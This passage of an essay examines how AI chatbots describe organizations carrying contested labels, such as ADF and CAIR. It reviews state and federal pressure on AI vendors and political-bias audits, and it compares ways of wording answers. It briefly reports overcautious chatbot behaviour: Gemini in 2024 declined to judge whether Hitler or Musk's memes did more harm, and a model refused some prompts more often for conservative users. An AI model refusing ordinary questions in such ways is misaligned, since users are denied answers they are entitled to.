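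States can punish false advertising, and if a company promises unbiased answers, a regulator can check its answers against that promise. But Bailey needed to show that the rankings were false, and "best to worst regarding antisemitism" has no single correct order. In the release, he cited as evidence that Trump moved the US embassy to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords, which established relations between Israel and several Arab states. Both facts concern policy toward Israel, and a person could accept them and still rank Trump low for other reasons, such as his remarks about American Jews or the people he has dined with.

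Calling ADF a hate group raises the same difficulty. A model could avoid part of the difficulty with the presidents by giving each one's record on several measures instead of ranking them.

The main objection to Bailey's demand is that the First Amendment doesn't let officials use their powers to make private companies change political speech. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, says Bailey's power to enforce consumer law doesn't entitle him to threaten an investigation to change how a chatbot ranks the president. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, calls the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous". The columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, which did not receive a letter.

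Their best precedent is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun rights organization, said that a New York regulator had pressed insurance companies to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials can't coerce private companies to punish or suppress speech. The Missouri case could differ, partly because courts have not firmly settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. But the rule against coercion would offer little protection if officials could avoid it by calling a political opinion a defective product.

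Bailey had made a similar argument himself. Platformer notes that he was a leading figure in *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which Missouri and Louisiana accused federal officials of pressing social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it didn't decide whether the pressure was lawful.

A demand like Bailey's can work without reaching court. Douek points out that companies have political reasons to appease officials even when the law is on their side, and that the records they hand over may embarrass them. For watchdog labels, the easiest way to appease officials would be to make a model stop mentioning the SPLC. The company would not have to change its published rules, so outsiders might notice only by comparing the model's answers over time. A Democratic attorney general could just as easily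 object to a chatbot that declined to call ADF a hate group.

### The federal order on "unbiased" AI

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Missouri's letters, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful when asked for facts or analysis, to put accuracy and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools.

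Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them in a prompt or they are "readily accessible to the end user". The order doesn't explain the second exception in detail, but it most likely means that a developer may build in a viewpoint if users can find out it is there, for example by reading the system prompt.

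That is a requirement to disclose the developer's own judgments, not to attribute someone else's. The order has no rule about naming the source of a label and doesn't mention watchdogs. But attribution fits both principles well. "The SPLC lists ADF as a hate group, and ADF rejects the label" is true, shows that the label is disputed, and identifies it as the SPLC's judgment.

It is harder to tell which principle the flat statement "ADF is a hate group" would break. If a developer trained a model to say it, an agency could reasonably call that a partisan judgment. If the model learned the phrase in pretraining, the developer didn't intend it, so the neutrality principle wouldn't clearly apply. An agency would then have to argue that the statement breaks the truth-seeking principle by hiding uncertainty. Omitting the listing from an answer to a direct question could also break the truth-seeking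 principle, since the listing is a fact.

The order's examples of ideology come from one political side. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favor, and lists "transgenderism" and systemic racism among the concepts it objects to. A vendor might conclude that criticism of a conservative Christian organization is riskier than criticism of a progressive one, especially since the FBI cut its ties with the SPLC a few months later. The two principles as written don't support that conclusion, but a company that wants to keep a contract may act on it before knowing how an agency will interpret them.

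The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, issued guidance on 11 December 2025 that requires agencies to put the two principles into their contracts for language models. Vendors must normally provide an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model and its limits, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about training, system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. The guidance discourages agencies from demanding the most sensitive technical details, such as a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior).

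A vendor can supply all of this without showing how its model describes any organization. The guidance asks for documents about the model but doesn't require the model to pass a standard test on contested labels. Still, under the order, a vendor must pay the cost of shutting the system down if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the principles and failed to fix the problem.

The federal order is easier to defend legally than Missouri's demand because the government is choosing what to buy. A police department can insist on a neutral research tool just as it can insist on a particular kind of car. That argument is weaker if the terms of a federal contract affect what a chatbot tells everyone else. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required health organizations to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive federal money, because the condition reached beyond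 the program the government was funding. A company could avoid the problem by giving agencies a separate version of its model or system prompt, though changing the model for everyone might be simpler.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. On the day the guidance came out, Trump signed another order telling the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". That could limit states' power to dictate chatbot answers, but it leaves open whether "ADF is a hate group" counts as a truthful output. No federal or state rule from 2026 appears to specify how models should describe particular organizations. A federal employee who objects to a chatbot's description of ADF can report it to the vendor, but would have to explain how it breaks one of the two general principles.

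## What audits show about how models describe organizations

Researchers have tested language models' politics many times, but no published audit appears to count how often models repeat a watchdog's label, attribute it to the watchdog or leave it out. The available evidence comes from tests of other things, so it shows only indirectly how models handle these labels.

Most audits measure ratings, stances or descriptions. A rating is a score, such as two out of five for objectivity. A stance is a position on an issue, such as whether a baker may refuse to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. A description is a model's answer when asked what an organization is or does. A model could give ADF a poor rating and disagree with it about every case it has brought, yet still describe it accurately and say who calls it a hate group. Another model could decline to take any stance on gay rights but write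 "the hate group ADF" in passing. Most audits are about stances, which are the easiest to test.

### Whether chatbots say who is behind a source

The closest evidence on attribution is an audit published in September 2026 by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. It covered 168 answers that seven chatbots gave to questions about elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 percent of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

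That is one answer out of about 81. A voter could see the publication's name without learning that a political network ran it, so naming a source isn't enough if the reader has never heard of it. The same is true of an answer that names the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) without explaining what it is. The comparison isn't exact because, unlike the SPLC, these sites disguise what they are. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells the kind of source label that the answers lacked.

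Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's chatbot Grok, also provides some evidence. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compares nearly all of its articles (883,858) with Wikipedia's. It also cites Taha Yasseri's earlier review of 1,800 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and their Grokipedia counterparts. Yasseri found that Grokipedia derives much of its text from Wikipedia but "privileges fluency and narrative over attribution".

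If that holds for labels, a model that rewrites Wikipedia's article on ADF might cut the SPLC's name. But Yasseri wrote about attribution in general, and nobody seems to have tested the "hate group" label in particular.

### How models rate think tanks

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank, has published the most relevant study of how models judge organizations. In *AI Models Rate ‘Right’ Think Tanks Lower*, Pinto, Gailes and Chew (2025) had models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek rate 26 prominent American think tanks. The models scored each one out of five on 12 criteria covering its research, institutional character and moral integrity.

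The American Spectator's *Artificial Intelligence Requires Human Understanding* reports that language models gave center-left think tanks an average rating of 3.9, left and center-right ones 3.4, and right-wing ones 2.8. Think tanks on the right scored 0.5 to 0.6 points lower than those equally far from the center on the left. On each side, those farther from the center also scored 0.5 to 0.6 points lower than the more centrist ones. The models therefore marked think tanks down about as much for being far from the center as for being on the right. AEI's supporters tend to compare the center-left's 3.9 with the right's 2.8, which combines the two effects.

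The gap was widest on objectivity, where center-left institutes averaged 3.4 and right-leaning ones 1.8. The averages were 4.4 and 3 on research quality, and 3.8 and 2.8 on moral integrity. These figures appear in an article by the Media Research Center (2025), the conservative group that runs MRC Free Speech America. The article counts Brookings and Third Way as center-left, and the Heritage Foundation, the America First Policy Institute and AEI itself as right-leaning. AEI was therefore reporting low scores for a group that includes itself, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study but doesn't make the scores wrong.

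A gap in ratings could reflect slant in the models or a real difference between the organizations. If Brookings checks its research more carefully than the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded to promote his agenda, a fair judge would give Brookings a higher score. If the two are equally careful, the same gap would be entirely due to slant. The scores alone don't show which is the case, and a reader who already has a view of the two institutes can't tell either.

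To measure quality independently, outside experts could check a sample of reports from each institute for errors without knowing who published them. Researchers could then see whether the models' ratings still differ between institutes with similar error rates. They could also swap the names, as Khan and colleagues did with news outlets. If a report's score changed when Heritage's name replaced Brookings's, the report's quality couldn't be the reason.

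AEI also found that the five companies' models largely agreed on the ranking. It concluded that the bias comes from how the models behave rather than from any one company or from user data. The agreement fits that conclusion, but the models would also agree if they had learned the same reputations from the same web pages, or if the ranking were roughly right.

The study's sentiment analysis, the part closest to measuring how models describe organizations, found more positive wording about left-of-center institutes. In two examples given by the Media Research Center, ChatGPT mentioned critics of AEI who cited "donor interest" and a possible lack of balance, while Gemini praised the Urban Institute's research methods as "rigorous". These examples come from different models writing about different institutes, so they don't show that either model has a double standard. A useful comparison would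 be between ChatGPT's descriptions of AEI and the Urban Institute, which also has donors.

Sentiment is also a poor guide to whether a description is fair. "The SPLC lists ADF as a hate group" is negative about ADF, and "a grand jury has indicted the SPLC" is negative about the SPLC, but both statements are true and relevant to some questions. A model could improve its sentiment score by leaving out such facts.

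AEI warns that such ratings could reinforce themselves, since writers and donors who consult chatbots may cite and fund the institutes that chatbots already rate highly. That seems plausible, especially where a donor sees only a score. A score of 1.8 for objectivity hides the reasons behind it, as does the yes-or-no field in a workplace giving filter. No one appears to have published a repeat of the study on late-2026 models, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed.

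### When models agree on the facts but not on the category

Models can also give an organization very different scores because they interpret the question differently. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), nine models scored political actors in regions with little data. On one scale, −10 meant revolutionary opposition to the regime and the highest scores meant being part of it. Five models gave Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Syria's government in December 2024, a score of −9 or −10, and four gave it between +7 and +8.

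The paper calls this a "referent problem". The models gave the same account of what the group had done but differed on which political order counted as "the regime". The group was revolutionary in relation to Assad's government and in power under the new order. Averaging the nine scores would give about −2, which would suggest a mild opponent of the government, a description that none of the models gave.

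Two models that define "hate group" differently could give Alliance Defending Freedom opposite scores even if they describe its statements the same way. Averaging the scores would make the organization look moderately hateful, while reporting their spread would make the models look unreliable. Asking each model which definition it used would explain both results.

Models also have trouble identifying far-left and far-right content from the text alone. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles by political leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 percent of "Far Left" content and only 2.0 percent of "Far Right" content, and often classified neutral articles as left-leaning. Both figures are low, which matters more than the gap between them. A model that so rarely labels far-right content as such is unlikely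 to over-apply "extremist" when it judges an organization by its writing alone. If it does use the word for a well-known organization, it may well be repeating what others have said.

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, tested whether models' ratings of the politics of news articles match how they write about the news. Across nine models, the ratings and summaries clustered toward the center. Grok 4 showed the most political character in its writing, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the commercial models at rating. A model's skill at recognizing slant therefore needs to be tested separately from its tendency to produce it. A pull toward the center would also make a model soften its description of any organization far from it, which may be fair to ADF but would understate the Klan's extremism.

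### What tests of political answers measure

Anthropic's Paired Prompts test, published in November 2025, checks whether a model helps both political sides equally well. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as matching requests about Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers and marked a model down if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

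Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66. Anthropic considers the first four about equal. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt, while the other models ran with theirs. Claude's system prompt includes instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic says system prompts can appreciably affect the results, so Claude's lead over GPT-5 may partly reflect this difference in system prompts.

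The test also covers mainly American politics, and each conversation is a single question and answer. Using Claude to grade Claude is an obvious concern. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as a check, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent agreement in a similar exercise with human graders.

A model can score high for even-handedness without covering both sides in each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35 percent of its answers, which is reasonable when a user has asked for a one-sided essay. But this limits what the test can show about labels, because a model could write equally strong essays for and against calling ADF a hate group, get a perfect score, and still state the label as fact when someone asks what ADF is.

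Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, respondents found the answers less biased and trusted them more.

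Democrats' agreement is the strongest part of this result, since they had little reason to complain of a slant in their own direction. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports a rerun on models released by late summer 2025, in which Democrats still saw a left-leaning slant in three of five models. Hall also objects to companies grading themselves, because models' judgments of bias often differ from the public's. Having GPT-5 check Claude's grading doesn't meet that objection, since both are models.

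But public opinion can't settle whether an answer is accurate, as Hall accepts. Hall recalls that in February 2024 Gemini wouldn't say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done society more harm, an answer that takes no side but is absurd. If most Americans thought "the SPLC lists ADF as a hate group" sounded left-wing, the sentence would still be true. To avoid this difficulty, the researchers mostly chose questions about values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, but questions about organizations usually mix values with facts.

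*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) used four methods to test 20 conversational models, mostly from 2024. Rozado compared the models' wording with phrases typical of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, classified their policy recommendations, scored the sentiment of their writing about 290 public figures, and gave the models three political quizzes. The results leaned left on all four methods, though by different amounts.

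The comparison of wording comes closest to measuring how models describe things. Rozado tested it on a million news articles from 48 outlets, and the results correlated strongly (0.80) with independent ratings of the outlets' politics. It could still mislead for a single organization. For example, "religious freedom" is one of the phrases typical of Republicans, and ADF uses it to describe its own cause. A model would therefore sound more Republican if it quoted ADF's description of itself than if it left that description out, whatever else it said. Rozado also suggests that some of the Democrats' phrases, such as "health insurance", may simply be more common in everyday English.

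In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and sorted the answers by whether they gave arguments from the left, the right or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 percent for Grok 4.3 and 7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

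The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus, so a model that left it out might just be accurate. That can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, and science doesn't settle whether the state should execute murderers. The Post's figures are also compatible with Anthropic's better ones for earlier models, since a model can write a good essay for either side when asked and still favor one side when the prompt doesn't specify which to argue.

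Companies' rankings depend heavily on the test. Rozado placed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash last of the 20 models and an early Grok second best. Four months later, the Stanford respondents saw Google's models as the least slanted and xAI's as the second most slanted, and in the rerun Grok was the most left-leaning. Newer model versions explain some of these differences. Even so, a company that wants to advertise its chatbot as neutral can probably find an audit that supports the claim. None of these audits shows whether a chatbot omits the SPLC's name.

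### How the user's words change the answer

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large experiment, tests whether a model's stance depends on how the user phrases the question. The researchers gave ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They compared the answers on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia.

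Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and an average of 4.2 percent for the three closed ones. The closed models differed widely on multiple-choice questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed their positions in less than 1 percent of pairs, but GPT-6 Luna did so in 20.9 percent, so a new model can still be swayed by loaded words.

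Loaded premises shifted the models' stances more than loaded terms did. On a five-point scale, opposing premises moved the stances apart by an average of 1.14 points, compared with 0.74 for opposing terms. A question such as "Why does ADF hate gay people?" contains both a loaded term and a loaded premise. These shifts aren't necessarily a fault, because the terms aren't exact synonyms and a premise gives the model something to respond to. But users learn little from asking about an organization if the model's stance depends on which side's vocabulary they use.

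The researchers also told the models about the user. Race, age, gender and education made little difference to the answers, but stated politics did. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The experiment measured stances on policy, and whether descriptions of organizations shift in the same way still needs to be tested. If they do, a liberal might read that ADF is a hate group while a conservative reads that the label is a smear, and both would come away more confident.

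Refusals make audit results harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59 percent of the prompts that described a user, and failed more often when the user was conservative, so the researchers left it out of that part of the analysis. An audit that counted only completed answers could make a model look even-handed when it had answered one side less often.

### Whether models treat the political sides alike

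Advocacy groups and partisan news sites have tested labels more directly, but only through spot checks, in which someone asks a few questions and reports the answers. A spot check can show that a chatbot gave a particular answer but not how often it does so, and the people who run these checks choose which answers to publish.

The audit that comes closest to testing a watchdog label concerns a government designation. On 17 April 2026 the Media Research Center (2026) asked seven chatbots, "Is Hezbollah a terrorist group? Yes or no?" Grok, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity answered yes. Claude instead wrote that "the answer depends on who you ask", and Gemini that it depended on which government or international body one consulted. The Media Research Center accused both of "carrying water for Hezbollah".

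Claude and Gemini were right that governments disagree. The United States lists all of Hezbollah as a terrorist organization, while the European Union lists only its military wing. But the user had asked for a yes or no. The Media Research Center's complaint about Claude also has some merit, because a list of who holds which view is not much use without an account of what Hezbollah has done. According to the center, Claude gave equal weight to the views of America's allies and adversaries, while Gemini at least mentioned rocket attacks on Israeli civilians.

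The chatbots that said yes answered in different ways. Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity said so in their own voice and then named governments that agree. Grok judged for itself by comparing Hezbollah's attacks on civilians with the criteria that most governments use. Meta AI said yes but ended by saying that it depends on who you ask. The seven answers to this one question about a designation included most of the options for handling the SPLC's label.

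The check doesn't show political slant, because it included no group to compare with Hezbollah. If Claude also wrote "it depends on who you ask" about National Action, a neo-Nazi group that Britain banned in 2016, it would be applying the same cautious rule to both groups. The critics' claim of slant would have some support if Claude called National Action terrorist without qualification. The check also doesn't show how Claude handles watchdog labels.

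The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, compared chatbots' answers about political violence in the weeks after Charlie Kirk's murder. Its article *‘It Was a Fatal Right-Wing Terrorist Incident’* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all named Kirk's murder when asked for a recent assassination "motivated by right-wing ideology". Officials had described the man charged with killing Kirk as left-leaning. Gemini called the murder the only fatal right-wing terrorist incident of the first half of 2025, although it happened in September. The question implied that there was a right-wing case to name, which may have encouraged the mistake. ChatGPT added that investigators hadn't confirmed such a motive.

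The best evidence of a double standard is a pair of answers from Perplexity. When asked whether the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump were left-wing violence, it replied that authorities had not clearly categorized them that way. When asked about the murder of Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator in Minnesota, it called the killing "indeed an example of right-wing violence", though the Free Beacon says the suspect's ideology was unclear. Perplexity cited the lack of a clear official classification in the first answer but applied its own label in the second. An audit of watchdog labels should check for the same pattern, in which models attribute the labels to watchdogs for one side's groups but state them as fact for the other's.

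Other comparisons in the article are weaker. Perplexity described the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 as right-wing violence but the violence during the 2020 protests over George Floyd's murder as "part of a complex social context". The Capitol riot was one event with one political aim, while the 2020 riots took place over months in many cities, so a fair writer might also describe them differently. According to the headline, chatbots called left-wing violence "exceptionally rare", but the quoted ChatGPT answer used the phrase for left-wing assassinations.

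The Free Beacon also asked Perplexity what antifa is. Perplexity described a loose movement of activists who oppose fascism, white supremacy and far-right extremism, with tactics that ranged from protest to property damage and physical altercations. The Free Beacon contrasts this with President Trump's order calling antifa a terrorist organization. That order is not backed by a terrorist list, so a model shouldn't present it as equivalent to the State Department's listing of Hezbollah, but a full answer would include the order and who issued it. Perplexity's description starts with what the activists say they oppose. The Free Beacon doesn't report testing whether Perplexity would also introduce the Proud Boys by their own stated aims.

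Two of the chatbots changed their answers after the Free Beacon asked for comment. Perplexity described Kirk's alleged killer as increasingly left-leaning. Gemini cited Hortman's murder instead of Kirk's, and Google said its engineers couldn't reproduce the first answer. The companies may have corrected the answers, the search results may have changed, or the chatbots may have answered differently by chance. With only one answer per question, it's impossible to tell which of these happened.

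Spot checks of newer versions have the same limits. *ChatGPT Says Trump Is Greatest Threat to Democracy Since Hitler* (Pariseau, 2026), written for the Media Research Center in September 2026, reports the answer described in its title. OpenAI responded that this "shouldn't happen" and that ChatGPT is "designed to be objective by default". It didn't dispute that the answer was real, but neither side indicated how common such answers are.

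If models do treat the two sides' organizations differently, pretraining may be part of the reason. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to a text. Across ten models and 37 languages, perplexity was higher for texts by far-right and nationalist parties than for texts by social-democratic ones. The results were similar before and after the models were trained to follow instructions, which suggests the difference arises in pretraining. Perplexity also correlated with how well models translated the texts.

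Findings about parties may not apply to advocacy groups, and a model can assign a text low probability because its style is unusual. Still, if models handle one side's language less well, they may summarize an organization's reply to a label less accurately than the label itself. Rozado found a milder slant in models that had been through pretraining only, but warns that these models often answer incoherently, which would make any slant look smaller. The difference may therefore not mean that later training adds to the slant.

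### Evidence from other countries

In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) report on eight free chatbots tested in 2025 on topics from 15 countries, not including the United States. The chatbots wrote short descriptions of subjects such as the caste system in India and corruption in Spain, and experts scored the descriptions from one to five for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. This is closer to testing descriptions than most of the American audits, because the chatbots were asked what something is rather than what to do about it.

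The chatbots generally sounded neutral. Average scores for neutrality ranged from 3.75 in Argentina and Indonesia to 4.69 in Britain, but scores for balance fell as low as 3.38 in Peru and 3.50 in France and India. Grok had the highest overall average, 4.59, and Meta AI the lowest, 3.63. A chatbot can evidently sound polite and even-handed while leaving people out, so tone is not a reliable way to judge descriptions of ADF.

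In the most relevant result, on political extremism in France, several chatbots focused on the far right and gave less attention to the far left, Islamist networks and state overreach. Some difference in attention is reasonable because the far right is a much larger force in French elections than the far left's militant fringe, but the experts thought the coverage was incomplete. A user who asked these chatbots which French groups are extremist would probably have received a list mostly from one side.

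The chatbots were also vague about some conflicts. On West Papua, where separatists are fighting Indonesian rule, they tended to write about "long-standing tensions" and omit many of the allegations against the security forces. They described the persecution of gay people in Egypt in detail, which the researchers attribute to decades of human rights reporting. Chatbots would probably also give fuller answers about a well-documented organization such as ADF than about a small group in Peru.

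Models also make factual errors, which audits don't always separate from bias. In May 2026 Forum AI reported on more than 3,100 questions it had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. The 90 percent figure combines three kinds of failure, so it doesn't measure how many answers were biased. An answer with the wrong election date, for example, would fail on accuracy even if the model had no political leaning.

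How models describe a political group or figure may depend as much on who holds power as on left and right. Fortune (2026) reports that a study by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found major AI systems, including American ones, more likely to refuse to criticize restrictive leaders or governments. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) measures how favorably four models rate world leaders and whether that favoritism carries over into agreement with false claims. Few other audits check whether a model's ratings affect anything else it writes.

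A reluctance to criticize governments would matter when models describe groups that governments have labeled extremist, because authoritarian states use such labels against their opponents. In 2021, a Russian court declared Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation extremist. That designation has legal force in Russia, but a model that called the foundation "a designated extremist organization" without saying who designated it would be presenting the Russian government's judgment as neutral. None of these audits reports how models describe the foundation.

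## Ways to write the answer and how to test them

No published audit measures how often models say which watchdog gave a label, so developers have to choose how to write the answer mostly by reasoning and then test it themselves. They can quickly check whether the same approach still seems fair when it describes an organization that conservatives have given such a label.

A model can mislead people about the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), the largest Muslim civil rights organization in the United States, in much the same ways as about Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF). On 29 September 2026, Florida's governor and Cabinet voted to designate more than 90 groups, including CAIR, as terrorist organizations, according to CBS News' *DeSantis, Florida Cabinet designate more than 90 groups as terrorist organizations* (2026). This government designation has legal force in Florida, unlike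 the Southern Poverty Law Center's (SPLC) label for ADF. But CAIR disputes it, and the judge hearing CAIR's lawsuit called the scheme novel, because such designations have historically been federal and aimed at foreign groups.

### Six forms of answer

The shortest answers apply the label without saying who assigned it. For ADF, a model might write, "Alliance Defending Freedom is an anti-LGBTQ hate group in Arizona. It files lawsuits over religion, abortion and sexuality." The equivalent for the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR) is "CAIR is a terrorist organization. It campaigns on behalf of American Muslims." Many readers who find one answer natural will be shocked by the other, though both present a disputed judgment as fact.

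With attribution, the ADF answer becomes "Alliance Defending Freedom is a Christian legal organization that files lawsuits over religion, abortion and sexuality. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a private advocacy group, lists it as an anti-LGBTQ hate group." The CAIR answer becomes "CAIR is a Muslim civil rights organization. The state of Florida has designated it a domestic terrorist organization." "Designated" is accurate for Florida but would be misleading for the SPLC because it is a private group. Readers of either answer learn who applies the label but not why.

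A fuller answer adds the watchdog's criteria and the organization's reply. An answer about ADF could read, "The SPLC lists ADF as a hate group, its term for organizations that malign a whole class of people. It cites ADF's 2003 defense of a Texas ban on gay sex and a book in which ADF's then president linked homosexuality to pedophilia. ADF calls the list bogus and says it respects the dignity of people it disagrees with." The claim about dignity comes from a statement that Catholic News Agency quotes.

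For CAIR, the fuller form would be "Florida designated CAIR a domestic terrorist organization in September 2026, alleging that it is a front for Hamas and the Muslim Brotherhood. CAIR denies this and says it works to protect civil rights and improve understanding of Islam. A federal judge let the designation take effect without deciding whether the allegation is true." These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which granted only a limited part of CAIR's request.

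A model can also describe relevant conduct before mentioning the label. An answer about ADF could read, "Alliance Defending Freedom has won Supreme Court cases for business owners who objected to making cakes or websites for same-sex weddings. In 2003 it defended a Texas law that banned gay sex. The SPLC lists it as a hate group, a label ADF rejects." An answer about CAIR could read, "CAIR takes up complaints of discrimination against Muslims. In 2007 federal prosecutors named it as an unindicted co-conspirator in a case about funding for Hamas, but did not charge it. Florida designated it a domestic terrorist organization in 2026, and CAIR is challenging the designation in court."

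Describing conduct first lets readers see some evidence before the label, but it also gives the model more power to steer them by leaving facts out. For example, Florida's action looks baseless without the sentence about 2007, and CAIR looks like little more than a suspect if the sentence about discrimination complaints is missing.

Some developers may prefer a model to mention the label only when the user asks about it. The model would describe ADF as "a Christian legal organization in Arizona that trains lawyers and files lawsuits over religion, abortion and sexuality." It would describe CAIR as "the largest Muslim civil rights organization in the United States, which takes up discrimination complaints and lobbies on issues that affect Muslims."

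Leaving out Florida's designation of CAIR could harm users. Knowingly giving a designated group "material support" is a felony there, punishable by up to 30 years in prison, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute and FIRE Urge Court to Block Florida's Designation* (2026). Someone in Miami who asks about CAIR before donating needs to know that. The SPLC's label carries no such penalty, so a developer who uses this form should make an exception for labels with legal consequences. CAIR's label would then appear more often than ADF's for a reason unrelated to politics.

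The last form is a verdict tied to a stated definition. For ADF, a model could write, "ADF isn't a hate group if the term requires advocating violence. If maligning gay people is enough, its statements from 2003 support the label, though its defenders deny that those statements represent ADF today." For CAIR, it could write, "Florida's main allegation wouldn't make CAIR a terrorist organization if the term means a group that carries out attacks. If acting as a front for Hamas is enough, the answer depends on whether that allegation is true, which the court has not decided."

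### Which form suits which question

For a general question such as "What is ADF?", attributing the label to the watchdog group adds one sentence and tells the user about a well-known criticism. Stating the label in the model's own voice saves a few words but hides whose judgment it is. The fuller form can turn a simple description into an account of a dispute. Describing the organization's conduct first works well if the user wants more than a couple of sentences. Mentioning the label only when asked keeps the answer short and on topic but leaves some users unaware of the dispute. Giving a verdict on the label answers a question the user hasn't asked.

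The question "Is ADF a hate group?" calls for a different form. Answering in the model's own voice is clear but overstates how settled the matter is. Attribution alone gives only the SPLC's view. Describing conduct first delays the answer, and a user who wanted a yes or no may stop reading before reaching it. The rule of mentioning the label only when asked doesn't settle how to answer, because the user has asked. The conditional verdict is the most direct honest answer, and including the criteria and reply from the fuller form lets the user check it.

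The same combination suits "Is CAIR a terrorist organization?", because a government designation doesn't show that anyone has tested the evidence in a hearing. CAIR received notice on 18 September and filed written objections a week later. Its lawyer attended the Cabinet meeting that approved the designation but had no opportunity to speak. CAIR could have appealed to a state court but sued in federal court instead.

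When someone asks a model for a list of hate groups in Arizona, the label determines which organizations are included. If the model heads the list "Hate groups in Arizona", it applies the label to every entry in its own voice, even if a note at the end mentions the SPLC. The heading can attribute the label instead, as in "Arizona organizations that the SPLC listed as hate groups in 2025". A short description of each organization's work would help readers tell a law firm from a Klan chapter.

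The fuller form is too long for a list of 20 organizations, since each would need three sentences. Reaching a verdict on each would require 20 investigations, some of groups with hardly any public record. A list of hate groups has to include the label, but the model can omit it from a list of Christian legal organizations if it does the same for Muslim ones. The model should also keep different sources' lists separate, because a reader couldn't tell Florida's list from the State Department's if both were combined under the heading "terrorist organizations".

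When a user demands a one-word answer, the model has to answer in its own voice, and "no" is as much a verdict as "yes". It can answer "disputed", which is true of both ADF and CAIR, and add a sentence of explanation if the user allows it. For the Klan, "disputed" would be absurd, and the right answer is "yes". If a few more words are allowed, the model could attribute the label as The New Republic does when it calls ADF "a Southern Poverty Law Center–designated hate group", though "listed" would be better than "designated". An answer this short has no room for the watchdog's reasons, the group's conduct or the group's reply, and it can give a conditional verdict only if the user has already supplied the definition.

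### When the answer is a field in a form

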